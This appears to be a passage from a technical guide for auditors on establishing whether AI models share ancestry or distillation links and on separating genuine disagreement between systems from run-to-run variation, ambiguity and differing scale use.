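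Before training, the developer draws every unit's weights at random in the same way, so every ordering of the units is equally likely. The usual training procedures then adjust each unit by the same rule, regardless of its position. If the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. The developer was therefore just as likely to end up with a shuffled copy of the finished model as with the model itself. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable. The auditor can make as many as needed without training anything.

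Suppose the auditor makes 99 copies of A with the units shuffled, then measures how closely the weights of each copy, and of the real A, resemble those of B. If A and B are unrelated, the real A is no more likely than any copy to be the closest match, so its chance of ranking first is exactly 1 in 100. If B descends from A, unit 500 in B will still resemble unit 500 in A. Shuffling breaks that correspondence in the copies, so the real A ranks first.

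The p-value is exact because it follows from the symmetry, not from an approximation. It is valid whatever data the developers used and requires no assumptions about how B was made. A developer can therefore test a rival's model without trusting the rival. The argument fails, however, for unusual training procedures that treat units differently according to their position.

With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. The paper gets much smaller values by pairing each unit in A with the most similar available unit in B and checking whether paired units have the same position in their models. For unrelated models, the pairing is a random shuffle with a known distribution. The test then combines results from all layers.

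The paper applied these tests to 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. According to public documentation, 69 of the pairs were related and 141 were not. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. For the Llama 2 pairs that the paper lists in detail, the layer-by-layer tests gave p-values too small for the computer to represent, below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. In a separate comparison of larger models, the test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

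The 69 related pairs are weaker evidence than 69 independent pairs would be, because the 21 models come from only six family trees and the same parent appears in many pairs. An auditor who tests many pairs should also set a strict p-value threshold, because at 0.05 about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs would look related by chance. A much stricter threshold would miss few related pairs, since their p-values were so small.

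### Models that have been rebuilt or disguised

Someone who copies a model can defeat the exact test by shuffling the copy's hidden units. The copy's output doesn't change, but its unit 500 no longer corresponds to unit 500 in the original. The test also requires the two models to have the same architecture. *Independence Tests for Language Models* therefore offers a second test that works even if the units have been shuffled or the architectures differ.

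In many current models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers computed from separate sets of weights, which the paper calls the gate and the up projection. Shuffling the gate weights without shuffling the up-projection weights in the same way would multiply the wrong numbers together and break the model. The second test pairs the units of A and B by how their gates respond to a set of texts, pairs them again by how their up projections respond, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They should agree if the models are related, even after shuffling, but there is no reason to expect agreement if the models are unrelated.

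This test doesn't give an exact p-value. It relies on the conjecture that nobody can disguise the gate without changing the up projection to match, and the paper doesn't prove this. In practice, the test's output behaved like a p-value. The values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and the value for every related pair was practically zero.

To imitate a determined copier, the paper took Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and retrained its 32 blocks of hidden units from scratch, one at a time. The test still found the relationship each time. For the paper's two models described earlier, which had the same data and architecture but different random starts, the test gave values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027 at four points in training. An auditor with a threshold of 0.05 would have called the pair related on the last value. Related pairs usually give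 values below 10⁻⁵⁰, so an auditor can use a much stricter threshold.

The second test can also show which parts of two models are related. Meta made its small Llama 3.2 models by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers were kept. This is useful when a developer has reused only part of another model. Neither test shows which model came first, or whether one was derived from the other or both from a third.

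### The residual-signature method

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, August 2026) describes a method with a similar purpose that is quicker and needs no texts. It relies on the fact that a block in most current models adds a correction to its input rather than replacing it. The method multiplies the block's incoming and outgoing weight matrices to get one square matrix, M. Shuffling the hidden units to disguise a model has no effect on M, because the shuffling cancels out in the multiplication.

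Training gives M a strong component along the identity matrix, the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. Since this happens in independently trained models too, it reveals nothing about ancestry. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, d is the number of rows in M, and I is the identity matrix. The remainder R is specific to the model. The method matches the blocks of two models, measures how similar their remainders are, and averages the results. Related models should score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.

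With Llama 2 as the reference, two fine-tuned descendants scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models with the same architecture scored close to zero. The paper's text gives all seven scores as below 0.00005, but its list of results includes one of 0.0004. Either figure is far below CodeLlama's score.

These results are preliminary. The main benchmark on language models tested 45 pairs of networks, each with about 30 million weights, drawn from only three original models. The method separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly, but so did a simple comparison of the weights until the researchers disguised some models. The method classifies two models as related if they score higher than every known unrelated model. With seven unrelated models for comparison, the guaranteed p-value is no lower than 1 in 8.

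The two models must also have the same number of layers and the same width, so this method can't replace the second test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The published comparison of methods doesn't include that test. Thakur and Khoury also tried to hide a relationship. In a small network, pushing the score down to the threshold made the model about 1.5% worse at its task, which a determined copier might accept.

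### Ancestry without the weights

An auditor without the weights cannot reliably identify related models by how similar their answers are, because related models can give different answers and unrelated models can give similar ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* measured how far several models' next-token predictions differed from those of Llama 2. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

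Separately trained models can also be mistaken for related ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* compared two small Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same text. The similarity between their outputs was 0.798, on a scale where identical models score 1. The similarity between one of the models and its own fine-tuned descendant was lower, at 0.771. A published method based on output similarity would have classified the two separately trained models as related, with a p-value below 0.00001.

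The paper proposes a test based on the order of the training data. Later training partly overwrites the effect of earlier training, so a language model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in its training than to passages from early on. A model fine-tuned from it inherits this pattern.

A's developer can test whether B descends from A by using the order of A's training data. The developer takes a random sample of passages from that data, records when A was trained on each one, and calculates the correlation between this order and the probability B assigns to each passage. If B was trained independently of A, the correlation should be close to zero. As long as the developer shuffled the data at random before training, as developers commonly do, every order was equally likely, so the test gives an exact p-value. Two models trained on the same data in different random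 orders count as independent.

Some passages are easier than others for any model to predict, which hides the pattern. The developer can reduce this noise by subtracting the predictions of a third model known to be unrelated to A. In the paper's trials, this cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. It gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models from the Pythia and OLMo families. Three of the weakest results came from small models that further training had badly damaged, so in those cases evading the test meant making the model much worse. The test also exposed an error in the documentation of a widely used research model, which says the developers removed duplicates from the training data. The model's predictions correlated with the order of the version with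 duplicates.

### What the training-order test requires

The developer must supply the training passages and their order. Many developers won't disclose this, for fear of copyright claims or of helping competitors. The paper suggests revealing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. Without at least this partial disclosure, only the developer can run the test, and an outsider has to trust the result.

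The tester also needs the suspect model's token probabilities, or must estimate them from its answers. For one OLMo model, sampling one token for each of three million passages was enough to get a p-value of 0.00016. By the paper's estimate, a full test would cost $179.20 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. That covers eight million short passages and, by the paper's arithmetic, 56 million one-token replies. The cost is small, and the harder part is sending so many unusual requests without the provider noticing.

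Another version of the test covers cases where the tester can only read text that the suspect model has already produced. It has two forms. The one that takes less compute needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. The other needs only a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat the last part of A's training several times with the data in different orders. Most of the evidence for it comes from very small models trained on children's stories, so it should count as preliminary.

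The reported trials covered models that had inherited A's weights. A model distilled from A's answers also depends on A's training run, but these trials don't show whether the test would detect it. If A and B both descend from a third model, C, A's training order isn't enough, and the auditor would need C's.

### Detecting distillation

Weight tests can't detect the connection created when a developer distills A by training a new model from scratch on its answers. Shuffling A's hidden units doesn't change its answers, so a student trained only on those answers can't inherit the order of the units. In Thakur and Khoury's trials, distilled students scored about 0.002, about the same as unrelated models.

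Researchers have therefore developed separate methods for detecting distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the answers of another (the teacher). The evidence for these methods is newer and weaker than the evidence for the weight tests.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a student model should predict its teacher's answers unusually well. This measure is unreliable on its own because some models write text that any model can predict easily. The paper therefore compares the student with an earlier version of itself and looks for the teacher whose answers became easier to predict by the largest margin.

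For example, suppose the student's average prediction error is 1.0 on answers from teacher X and 1.4 on answers from teacher Y. An earlier version of the student had errors of 1.1 and 1.9 on the same answers. The student predicts X better, but its error fell by only 0.1 on X and by 0.5 on Y, so Y is more likely to be the teacher.

Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 students they had distilled from three known teachers. Given four candidates, the method picked the right teacher for every student. Without the earlier version, the same measure of prediction error picked the right teacher for 29% of one teacher's students and none of the other two teachers' students. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

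This near-perfect result comes from an easier problem than the auditor's. Every student had exactly one teacher, the teacher was always among the candidates, and distillation was the last stage of training. The researchers had also dropped five students that distillation had failed to improve. An auditor usually doesn't know whether there was a teacher at all. For that case, Rawat and colleagues require the same candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin on each of two separate sets of prompts. They set the margin using models whose history they know, and such models are scarce.

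Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to released models. Among the candidates, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for QwQ-32B. They present this as evidence of possible distillation. The method can't establish more than that when nobody outside the company knows the true history.

The paper describes its method as black-box, but the auditor needs the probabilities the student assigns to text the auditor supplies, which many commercial services don't offer. The auditor also needs the student's earlier version, ideally from before any contact with the suspected teacher. If the developer had already distilled that version from the same teacher, the subtraction would remove much of the signal.

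### Expert signatures and shadow models

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks (the experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, expect a student model's routing to resemble its teacher's. To look for this resemblance, they record which experts the router chooses for which subjects and which experts it tends to use together.

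Most auditors can't see the routing inside a commercial model, and some models have no experts to route between. The researchers therefore train two shadow models, one to imitate the teacher's answers and one to imitate the student's. Each shadow is a mixture of experts, so the researchers can examine and compare the routing of the two shadows.

Li and colleagues report accuracy above 94% across their settings, and 100% when they used shadows for both sides. These figures come from nine pairs of students. In each pair, only one student had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and the method had to identify it. Guessing would get all nine right about once in 512 attempts, so the result is probably not luck. But the trial doesn't yield a false-alarm rate, because the method only chose between two students, one of which was known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1. An auditor with a single suspect model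 can't assume that it learned from another model. All the pairs also shared one teacher and one student architecture, so this evidence is preliminary too.

The teacher's developer must plant a watermark in advance, by altering how the model chooses words so that its answers carry a hidden statistical pattern. A student trained on those answers may reproduce the pattern, and someone who knows what to look for can then detect it. A missing watermark is poor evidence that no distillation took place, because the developer may never have planted one or further training may have removed it. Rawat and colleagues cite work showing that watermarks often weaken or disappear in this way, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* cites a similar finding.

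The companies whose models are at risk mostly rely on checks of their own records, such as the network addresses behind large volumes of requests. An auditor can ask for the results of those checks but can't reproduce them without the records.

### What a pass means

When two models pass a weight test, *Independence Tests for Language Models* counts them as independent even if their developers used exactly the same training data or one model was distilled from the other. A pass is therefore no evidence against copied outputs, shared data or shared design. The auditor should write "we found no evidence of shared weights" rather than "the models are independent".

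A pass is also more informative when the test reliably catches real cases. A p-value of 0.6 means that the test found nothing unusual, not that the models are 60% likely to be unrelated. That result is good evidence against common ancestry if the test nearly always catches related models, as the weight tests did in the published trials. But a test that catches a quantised substitute less than one time in five provides hardly any evidence when it finds nothing. The audit report should therefore give the test's detection rate alongside its result, and state what kind of model researchers measured that rate on.

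| Test | Access the auditor needs | What a positive shows | What a negative leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | Repeated answers from the service and from a trusted copy, at the same settings | The service's answers differ from the named model's, because of a different model, hidden instructions or different settings | Slight changes such as quantisation; occasional substitution; a provider that recognises the test |
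| Rank-based uniformity test | One answer per prompt from the service, and a trusted copy of the model | The same as for the equality test | Differences that the score doesn't register; a provider that recognises the auditor |
| Exact weight test (shuffled copies) | Both models' weights, with the same architecture | Common ancestry, with an exact p-value | Disguised copies; distillation; shared data |
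| Second weight test (matched units) | Both models' weights; architectures may differ | Common ancestry, and which parts are related, without an exact p-value | Disguises nobody has tried; distillation; shared data |
| Residual signatures (preliminary) | Both models' weights, with the same depth and width, and unrelated models for comparison | Probable common ancestry | Deliberate suppression of the signal; distillation; shared data |
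| Training-order test | The developer's ordered training data, and token probabilities or very many answers from the suspect | The suspect depends on that training run, most likely through inherited weights | Heavily retrained descendants; a common ancestor whose training order nobody disclosed; shared data in a different order |
| Reference-based distillation detection (preliminary) | Token probabilities from the student and an earlier version of it, and answers from candidate teachers | One candidate is the likeliest teacher | Teachers not among the candidates; several teachers; distillation before the earlier version |
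| Expert signatures with shadow models (preliminary) | Answers from teacher and student, and the means to train shadow models | The suspect's routing resembles the teacher's more than a comparison model's does | Most cases with a single suspect, because the false-alarm rate is unknown |
| Watermark | The student's answers, and the key to a watermark the teacher's developer planted earlier | The student probably learned from watermarked answers | Distillation from answers without a watermark; a watermark that later training removed |

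## Separating disagreement from run-to-run variation

Once the auditor knows which models are answering, the next step is to measure how much each one's answers vary. If A and B give different answers in one run each, that shows the systems can conflict, but not that they usually do. If A answers yes in 70% of its runs and B in 40%, a single run of each will conflict 54% of the time. In more than a fifth of those conflicts, A will answer no and B yes, so a report based on one of them would get the two systems' tendencies backwards.

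The amount of variation depends on the model and the task. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a trial in which eight models answered each of 77 questions from the American law-school admission test five times. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of the questions, while a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so on 22.1%. The auditor therefore has to measure the variation for the systems and items being audited.

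### Excess disagreement

The auditor puts each item to systems A and B k times each, using a fresh conversation every time and the same prompt and settings. For each item, the auditor then compares every answer from A with every answer from B. The share of these pairs that conflict is the disagreement between the systems. Comparing A's answers with one another, and B's with one another, gives the disagreement within each system. Excess disagreement is the disagreement between the systems minus the average disagreement within them.

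To see what this measures, let a(c) be the probability that A gives answer c, and b(c) the probability that B does. Two runs agree if both give the same answer, so:

Between A and B: 1 − Σ a(c)b(c)

Within A: 1 − Σ a(c)²

Within B: 1 − Σ b(c)²

Each sum covers all possible answers. Subtracting the average of the last two lines from the first cancels the ones and leaves:

Excess = ½ Σ a(c)² + ½ Σ b(c)² − Σ a(c)b(c) = ½ Σ [a(c) − b(c)]²

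Excess disagreement is therefore half the sum of the squared differences between the two systems' answer probabilities. It is zero only when A gives each answer as often as B does. On a yes/no item, it equals the squared difference between their probabilities of answering yes. Two systems that each answer yes or no at random conflict half the time, but their excess disagreement is zero. If A always answers yes and B always answers no, their excess disagreement is 1.

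Genuine disagreement, as defined here, requires A and B to conflict with each other more often than either conflicts with itself. A positive excess shows only that they conflict more often than the average of their two self-conflict rates. A yes/no item meets the definition exactly when the systems lean opposite ways. If A answers yes 90% of the time and B 60%, the excess is 0.09, but both usually answer yes. They conflict in 42% of comparisons, which is less than B's 48% conflict with itself. The auditor should therefore report all three rates along with the excess.

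### A single yes/no item

Suppose system A outputs "yes" in 7 of 10 runs and system B does in 4 of 10. Pairing each run of A with each run of B gives 100 pairs. In 42 of them A outputs "yes" and B outputs "no", and in 12 A outputs "no" and B outputs "yes", so the disagreement between the systems is 0.54.

The disagreement within each system is the share of pairs of distinct runs that conflict. Of the 45 such pairs in each system, 21 conflict for A (0.47) and 24 for B (0.53). The average is 0.50, which leaves an excess of 0.04. Putting the observed shares into the formula gives lower values, 0.42 for A and 0.48 for B, because it also counts ten pairs per system in which a run is compared with itself, and those can never conflict. The average then falls to 0.45, and the excess rises to 0.09.

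The naive method overstates the excess most when there are few runs. If two systems are identical, and two runs of either one disagree 20% of the time, then using five runs per item will produce an apparent excess of four percentage points. Adding items won't reduce this error, because it has the same sign on every item.

The corrected figure can be negative on some items. If each system says yes in 5 of its 10 runs, the figure is −0.06. The auditor should keep the negative values, since they offset items where chance made the difference look too large.

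Even the corrected 0.04 may be due to chance. If the 20 answers, 11 yes and 9 no, were divided at random into two sets of ten, the yes answers would split at least as unevenly as seven to four about 37% of the time (exact test, p ≈ 0.37). Ten runs of each system on this item are therefore far too few to show that the systems differ.

### Pooling the items

Averaging over many items can reveal a difference that no single item can show. The auditor averages the excess across items, then uses a permutation test to check whether that average is larger than chance would produce. The test reshuffles answers as in model equality testing, but within each item separately. For each shuffle, the auditor mixes the answers from A and B on each item, deals them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculates the average excess over all items. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give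 an average at least as large as the observed one.

If A and B answered every item with the same probabilities, the labels "A" and "B" would carry no information, and the real average would be typical of the shuffled averages. The shuffling has to stay within each item, because moving answers between items would mix clear cases with borderline ones, and the shuffled data would no longer resemble two copies of one system answering these questions.

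If 20 items each showed a split of seven to four, in either direction, the p-value would be about 0.02. With 100 such items it would be far below 0.001, although no item would be convincing alone.

The test assumes that the auditor collected all the runs under the same conditions. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) shows how easily this assumption can fail. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations, twice a day for 30 days, to score 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5. Both runs on a given day listed the actions in the same order, but the order changed each day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes this mostly to the new order, since one more day of news could hardly change the judgment of actions taken months or years earlier. Three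 of the services also changed during the month, with little or no sign in the interface.

An auditor who runs system A on Monday and system B on Friday could mistake changes between those days for disagreement. Alternating the runs and giving both systems the same item orders avoids most of this problem.

### More runs or more items

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of noise in a comparison of two models' scores. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, because another equally good set would have given a somewhat different result. Their variances add up to the total variance.

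Wang measured prediction noise and data noise on many pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually larger when both models answer the same questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Averaging over repeated runs therefore makes a comparison much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a comparison that ignores the pairing of questions and uses one run can only detect a difference of at least about 11 percentage points. Pairing the questions and averaging over runs lowers that minimum to between two and four points.

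Wang also had to correct for comparing runs with themselves. With five runs per question, the uncorrected estimate of data noise was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

All of Wang's data concern whether answers were right, and the balance may differ for conflicts between answers, but the distinction applies to any audit. More runs reduce only prediction noise. That is also the only noise the permutation test deals with, because it tests whether the systems differ on these particular items. The regulator's claim is about "advertisements like these", so its auditor also has to allow for the choice of advertisements. A simple way to do this is the bootstrap, in which the auditor draws 250 items at random from the 250 tested, allowing repeats, recalculates the average excess, and repeats both steps a thousand times. If the result often falls below the plan's threshold of 10 percentage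 points, the claim might well have failed on another sample of advertisements.

Wang also describes a real difference that may not matter, between two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on each of 100 true-or-false questions. With enough runs the difference becomes statistically certain, yet if each model answered by majority vote over many runs, both would get every question right. An average excess of 10 points could come from systems that always conflict on a tenth of the advertisements and behave identically on the rest, or from systems whose probabilities of answering "acceptable" differ by about 32 points on every advertisement. Looking at a few advertisements could resolve only the first case, so the auditor should show how the excess is spread over the advertisements.

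### The selection trap

People who report a disagreement usually list the items on which the systems conflicted. If they ran each system only once, most of those conflicts may be run-to-run variation.

Suppose systems A and B are tested on 1,000 items. On 50 of them, A and B always give opposite answers. On each of the other 950, both systems have the same answer rates: 90% for one answer and 10% for the opposite one. The systems don't differ on these items, but a run of A and a run of B will still conflict with probability 0.18. Comparing one run of each system will therefore flag all 50 items with a stable disagreement and about 171 of the others, so fewer than a quarter of the roughly 221 flagged disagreements are stable.

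Suppose the reporter then runs the 221 items again and keeps those that conflict a second time. All 50 divided items conflict again, along with about 31 of the others. Noise still makes up 38% of the new list of 81, even though every item on it has conflicted twice. Neither system has changed, although the drop from 221 to 81 might suggest that one has.

Measuring excess disagreement over all 1,000 items separates real disagreement from run-to-run variation. The two systems conflict with each other on 22.1% of comparisons, and each system's own answers conflict between runs on 17.1%. The difference, 5%, is the true share of items on which the systems disagree. The calculation must include the items that didn't conflict, because the 221 flagged items were selected for conflicting in the first run and therefore show 100% conflict in that run.

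If the regulator needs to know which advertisements divide the systems, the auditor can run each flagged one ten more times on each system and count only the new runs. A system that gives its rarer answer 10% of the time will give it six or more times in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten runs. Fresh runs would therefore separate the 50 divided items from the rest almost perfectly. Some real items will be less clear-cut, and those on which a system's answers split nearly 50/50 will need more runs or a verdict of "undecided".

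### The subtraction applied to published results

For scores on a scale, the auditor can use the average gap between two scores in place of the conflict rate. The excess is again zero only when each system gives every score as often as the other does. In Vasilyev's study, two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, and two different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88. Every pair of different models had an excess of at least 0.2 points. Two settings of one model, Claude Opus 5, differed from each other by 0.38 points, about as much as each differed from itself, so anyone who saw only one run of each might have reported a disagreement between them.

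*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) likewise found that two models of the same generation from one company can give answers as similar as those one model gives when it is run twice.

Opposite judgments also need to be compared with how often each model contradicts itself. On average, in 4.3% of comparisons between two of Vasilyev's models, one judged a presidential action beneficial and the other judged it harmful. But Gemini contradicted itself in this way almost 4% of the time, while the Claude models did so less than 1% of the time.

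Run-to-run variation can be much larger when the rules are unclear. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) had four models act as customer-service agents and decide on product returns under Amazon's published policy. It used cases where the policy allows more than one reading, each with seven possible outcomes, such as a full refund, a replacement or a refusal. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases, which the paper presents as evidence that leading models "fundamentally disagree".

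The researchers also ran each model three times on 98 of the cases. On average, two runs of the same model matched 44.7% of the time, ranging from 28.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 69.5% for GPT-4.1. The 4.2% isn't comparable with these figures, because four answers all match far less often than two do. A model split evenly between two outcomes would give the same outcome in half of all pairs of runs, but in only one out of eight sets of four.

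The paper's figures for pairs of models can be compared fairly with how often each model conflicts with itself. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with each other in 21.1% of cases, so they conflicted in 78.9%. GPT-4.1 conflicted with itself in 30.5% and GPT-5 in 65.8%, an average of about 48%. The conflict between the two models therefore exceeds their average conflict with themselves by about 31 percentage points. For GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-35B, which agreed in 41.7% of cases, the excess is about 16 points. These models differ by more than their own variation, but by much less than the 4.2% suggests. Another model played the customer, and its replies also varied from run to run. This raises the conflict within models as well as between them, so the subtraction removes at least part of its effect.

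In other tasks, the differences between systems are clearly larger than the variation between runs of one system. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for the German public sector in which language models judge other models' answers. When GPT-4o Mini scored the same answers ten times, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality being judged. Across three judges from different companies, it was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as large.

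This is good evidence that the choice of judge affects the scores, though the researchers measured run-to-run variation for only one of the three judges. The scores also differed systematically, with GPT-4o Mini rating answers lowest for faithfulness to their source on 90% of the samples. It accepted only explicit support in the text, while Llama 3.3 70B also accepted what the text implied. The judges may therefore have applied different definitions of "faithful", which repeated runs can't reveal.

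### Consistent answers can be wrong

If A gives the same answer ten times and B wavers, that does not by itself show that A is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well a model's agreement with itself predicts correctness. Fifty-three members of a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, asking a model each question 50 times. The questions were graduate-level science questions from GPQA and problems from an American mathematics competition.

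Self-agreement was a weak sign of correctness. Its rank correlation with whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on the science questions. It gave one answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, but that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Some of the consistency came from the order of the answer options. Ding gave two of the models 48 of the science questions with the options in the original order and in two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. A model can therefore pass a repetition test because it keeps choosing the same position in the list.

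*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, notes two weaknesses in this evidence: the participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which version of each model answered. Ding also warns that the answer key may be wrong for a few of the science questions. But a smaller rerun with one fixed prompt and recorded versions found the same pattern: GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. An auditor can use repeated runs to establish a system's answer, but needs other evidence to establish whether that answer is right.

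### Setting the temperature to zero

At temperature zero, a system should never conflict with itself, so one run of each system might seem to be enough. Yang and Wang rely on this reasoning when they appeal to fixed decoding.

Many services don't give repeatable answers even at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. The main reason, according to a passage Willison quotes from it, is that the load on the service varies. A service processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the calculation, which is enough to change the answer when two fragments are almost equally probable. Vasilyev cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at temperature zero, and Dalerci and colleagues' judge's output varied even though they had also fixed its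 random seed. Some services don't let users choose a temperature at all, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes of GPT-5.

An auditor who runs a model on their own hardware can avoid run-to-run variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable but makes it run about 34% slower on average. The software also works at higher temperatures, by fixing the seed of each request.

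But exact repeatability only fixes one draw, so it doesn't show how close the system was to answering differently. Suppose the answer is a single word, and A gives yes a probability of 51% while B gives it 49%. At temperature zero, A always says yes and B always says no. Their measured excess disagreement is 1, the maximum, although their probabilities differ by only two points and the excess at ordinary sampling would be 0.0004. Temperature zero can also hide a difference. If A gives yes 95% and B gives it 55%, both always say yes, so their answers don't reveal the 40-point gap.

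Wang measured the noise in results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of it was prediction noise, which comes from randomness in each answer. At 0.2, the answers were less random and most of the noise was data noise, but the total was about the same. Repeating the same questions can't reveal data noise, because it comes from which questions happened to be in the test.

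Temperature zero is the right setting if the system's users run it that way, since the audit should test what they will get. If the two systems' answers then conflict on every run, the systems really do differ on that exact prompt. But temperature zero does not remove sensitivity to wording, so the auditor still has to reword the items.

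## Checking that both systems answered the same question

Suppose the regulator's auditor asks both systems whether an advertisement's claim that a vitamin drink "supports your immune system" is acceptable. System A accepts the claim in all ten runs and system B rejects it in all ten, so run-to-run variation can't explain the difference. But A may have taken "acceptable" to mean that the rules permit the wording, while B took it to mean that scientific evidence supports the claim. If so, they answered different questions, and more runs wouldn't reveal that.

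Ambiguity can make two systems' answers differ consistently even when the systems don't actually disagree. The same can happen if the systems use the answer scale differently, if one of them reacts to a detail of wording or layout, or if the scorer misjudges their answers.

### Ambiguous questions

The auditor first lists the ways a sensible person might read the item, ideally with help from someone who hasn't seen the answers. The auditor then writes a separate version of the question for each reading and defines its key terms. For the drink advertisement, one version is "Do the attached rules permit this wording?" and another is "Does published research support this claim?" Both systems answer each version several times, in a new conversation each time. If A and B agree on every version, they originally disagreed about what the question meant. If they still conflict on a version that can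 be read only one way, they disagree about the advertisement.

The auditor can also show each system the original question with the list of readings and have it choose one before answering. But the list may suggest a reading that the system would not have used on its own, so the answers to the separate versions are better evidence.

Clearer instructions can greatly increase agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 models and three doctoral students classified 100 texts from each of 14 published political-science studies, all using the same written rules. When the task was to identify texts about an adversary's domestic politics, the students' agreement was only about 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers added clearer definitions, lists of what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, the students'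 agreement rose to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with the students almost as closely as the students agreed with each other.

But two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the new rules, perhaps because the rules were more complicated. The auditor should therefore add a few items whose correct answers are clear from the definitions. If a system gets those wrong, it isn't following the definitions, and the auditor can't treat its other answers as answers to the clarified question.

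The same study gives a rough idea of how much disagreement ambiguity can explain. When all three students gave a text the same label, two models picked at random differed about 8% of the time. When the students split, two models differed about 24% of the time. Judging from their agreement rates, the students split on about 28% of the texts, so those texts account for a little over half of the disagreement between models.

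This estimate is approximate because three people can agree on an ambiguous text by chance, and because the students, who were also the study's authors, did no practice rounds and did not discuss difficult cases. Still, it suggests that ambiguity is a common cause of conflict between models but not the only one.

### Different use of the scale

Two systems can judge an item the same way and still give it different labels or numbers. The Lenz fact-checking study gave each of its five verdicts a short definition, but the systems used the verdicts at very different rates. According to Jordanov and colleagues, Google's Gemini rated 60% of claims "True" and 7% "Mostly True", while Perplexity's Sonar rated 32% "True" and 28% "Mostly True". These two systems gave different verdicts on 51% of the claims, more than any other pair.

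Suppose Gemini and Sonar had ranked the claims in the same order, from most to least true, and differed only in where they drew the lines between verdicts. Given how often each system used each verdict, they would still have differed on about 48% of the claims, always by one step. They actually differed on 51%, which is only slightly more.

This doesn't show that the two rankings were the same, because the published rates for pairs don't measure how far apart the verdicts were. Some conflicts in the study, such as True against False, were too wide to be explained by labelling alone. But the conflict rate alone can't distinguish a difference of opinion from a difference in labelling. As a fact-checking company, Lenz also has a commercial interest in finding that leading models disagree.

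In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri directly measured how models use number scales. They used the part of 1,946 earnings calls, held by large American companies in 2024, in which managers answer analysts' questions. Seven models, each from a different developer, scored every call on thirteen measures, such as how positive the managers sounded or how much political risk they described. All the models received the same definitions, scales and instructions, and ran at temperature zero.

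On average, the rank correlation between two models was 0.52. A rank correlation is 1 if both models put the calls in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. To find out where the differences came from, Boustanifar and Mansouri treated each score as a sum:

Score = overall average + call effect + developer effect + remainder

The call effect is what the models agree on, for example that one company's managers sounded more positive than another's. The developer effect is a constant offset, as when one model scores every call higher than the others. The remainder is specific to one model and one call. The table gives each part's share of the total variance for some of the measures.

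| Measure | Shared between models | Developer's offset | Specific to model and call | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% | 0.85 |
| Political risk (five models) | 47.9% | 4.9% | 47.2% | 0.52 |
| Uncertainty | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.9% | 0.64 |
| Integrity | 12.8% | 58.8% | 28.4% | 0.32 |
| Specificity ratio | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% | 0.23 |
| Average of all thirteen | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 0.52 |

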